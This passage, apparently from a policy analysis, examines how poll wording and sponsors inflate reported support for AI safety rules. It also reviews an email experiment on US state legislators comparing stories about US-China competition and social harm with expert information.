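Polls also exaggerate public support for safety rules when they don't mention drawbacks. Hardly anyone opposes an off switch if the question names no disadvantage. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions about federal oversight. It was lowest for government testing of models for national security risks, where critics' objections included slower American development. Many pollsters also have clients with an interest in the answer. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports a poll commissioned by a coalition of artists and writers whose work AI threatens. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose of using leading questions and false choices in a survey on AI. ITIF has an interest too, since it wants faster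 automation, but the complaint applies to polls on both sides.

Politicians may therefore reasonably discount an 80% majority. The figures that survive a stated objection, mostly between 55% and 70%, are harder to dismiss.

### Whether the argument moves officials

Only one of these experiments, reported in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), studied lawmakers. In late 2021, the researchers sent each of roughly 7,300 American state legislators one of six emails about AI. Some told a story, such as one about growing competition between the United States and China or a wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and a control group received only basic details about the organisation behind the emails.

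*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that, compared with control emails, stories raised legislators' engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%. The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked a link or signed up for an online seminar. Emails about economic and geopolitical competition did no better than those about ethical and social harm among legislators of either party.

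This is a careful experiment on real legislators, but opening a link is very different from voting against a safety rule. State legislators also hear less about national security than officials in Washington do, and the study predates the chatbot boom. The experiment suggests that the China argument gets officials' attention, but no more than stories about victims do.

The evidence shows that race talk can turn some voters against safety rules, especially when nobody answers it, but it rarely creates a majority against them. So if race talk does crowd out safety rules, it probably does so through officials and the companies that lobby them, though nobody has shown experimentally that it changes officials' decisions.
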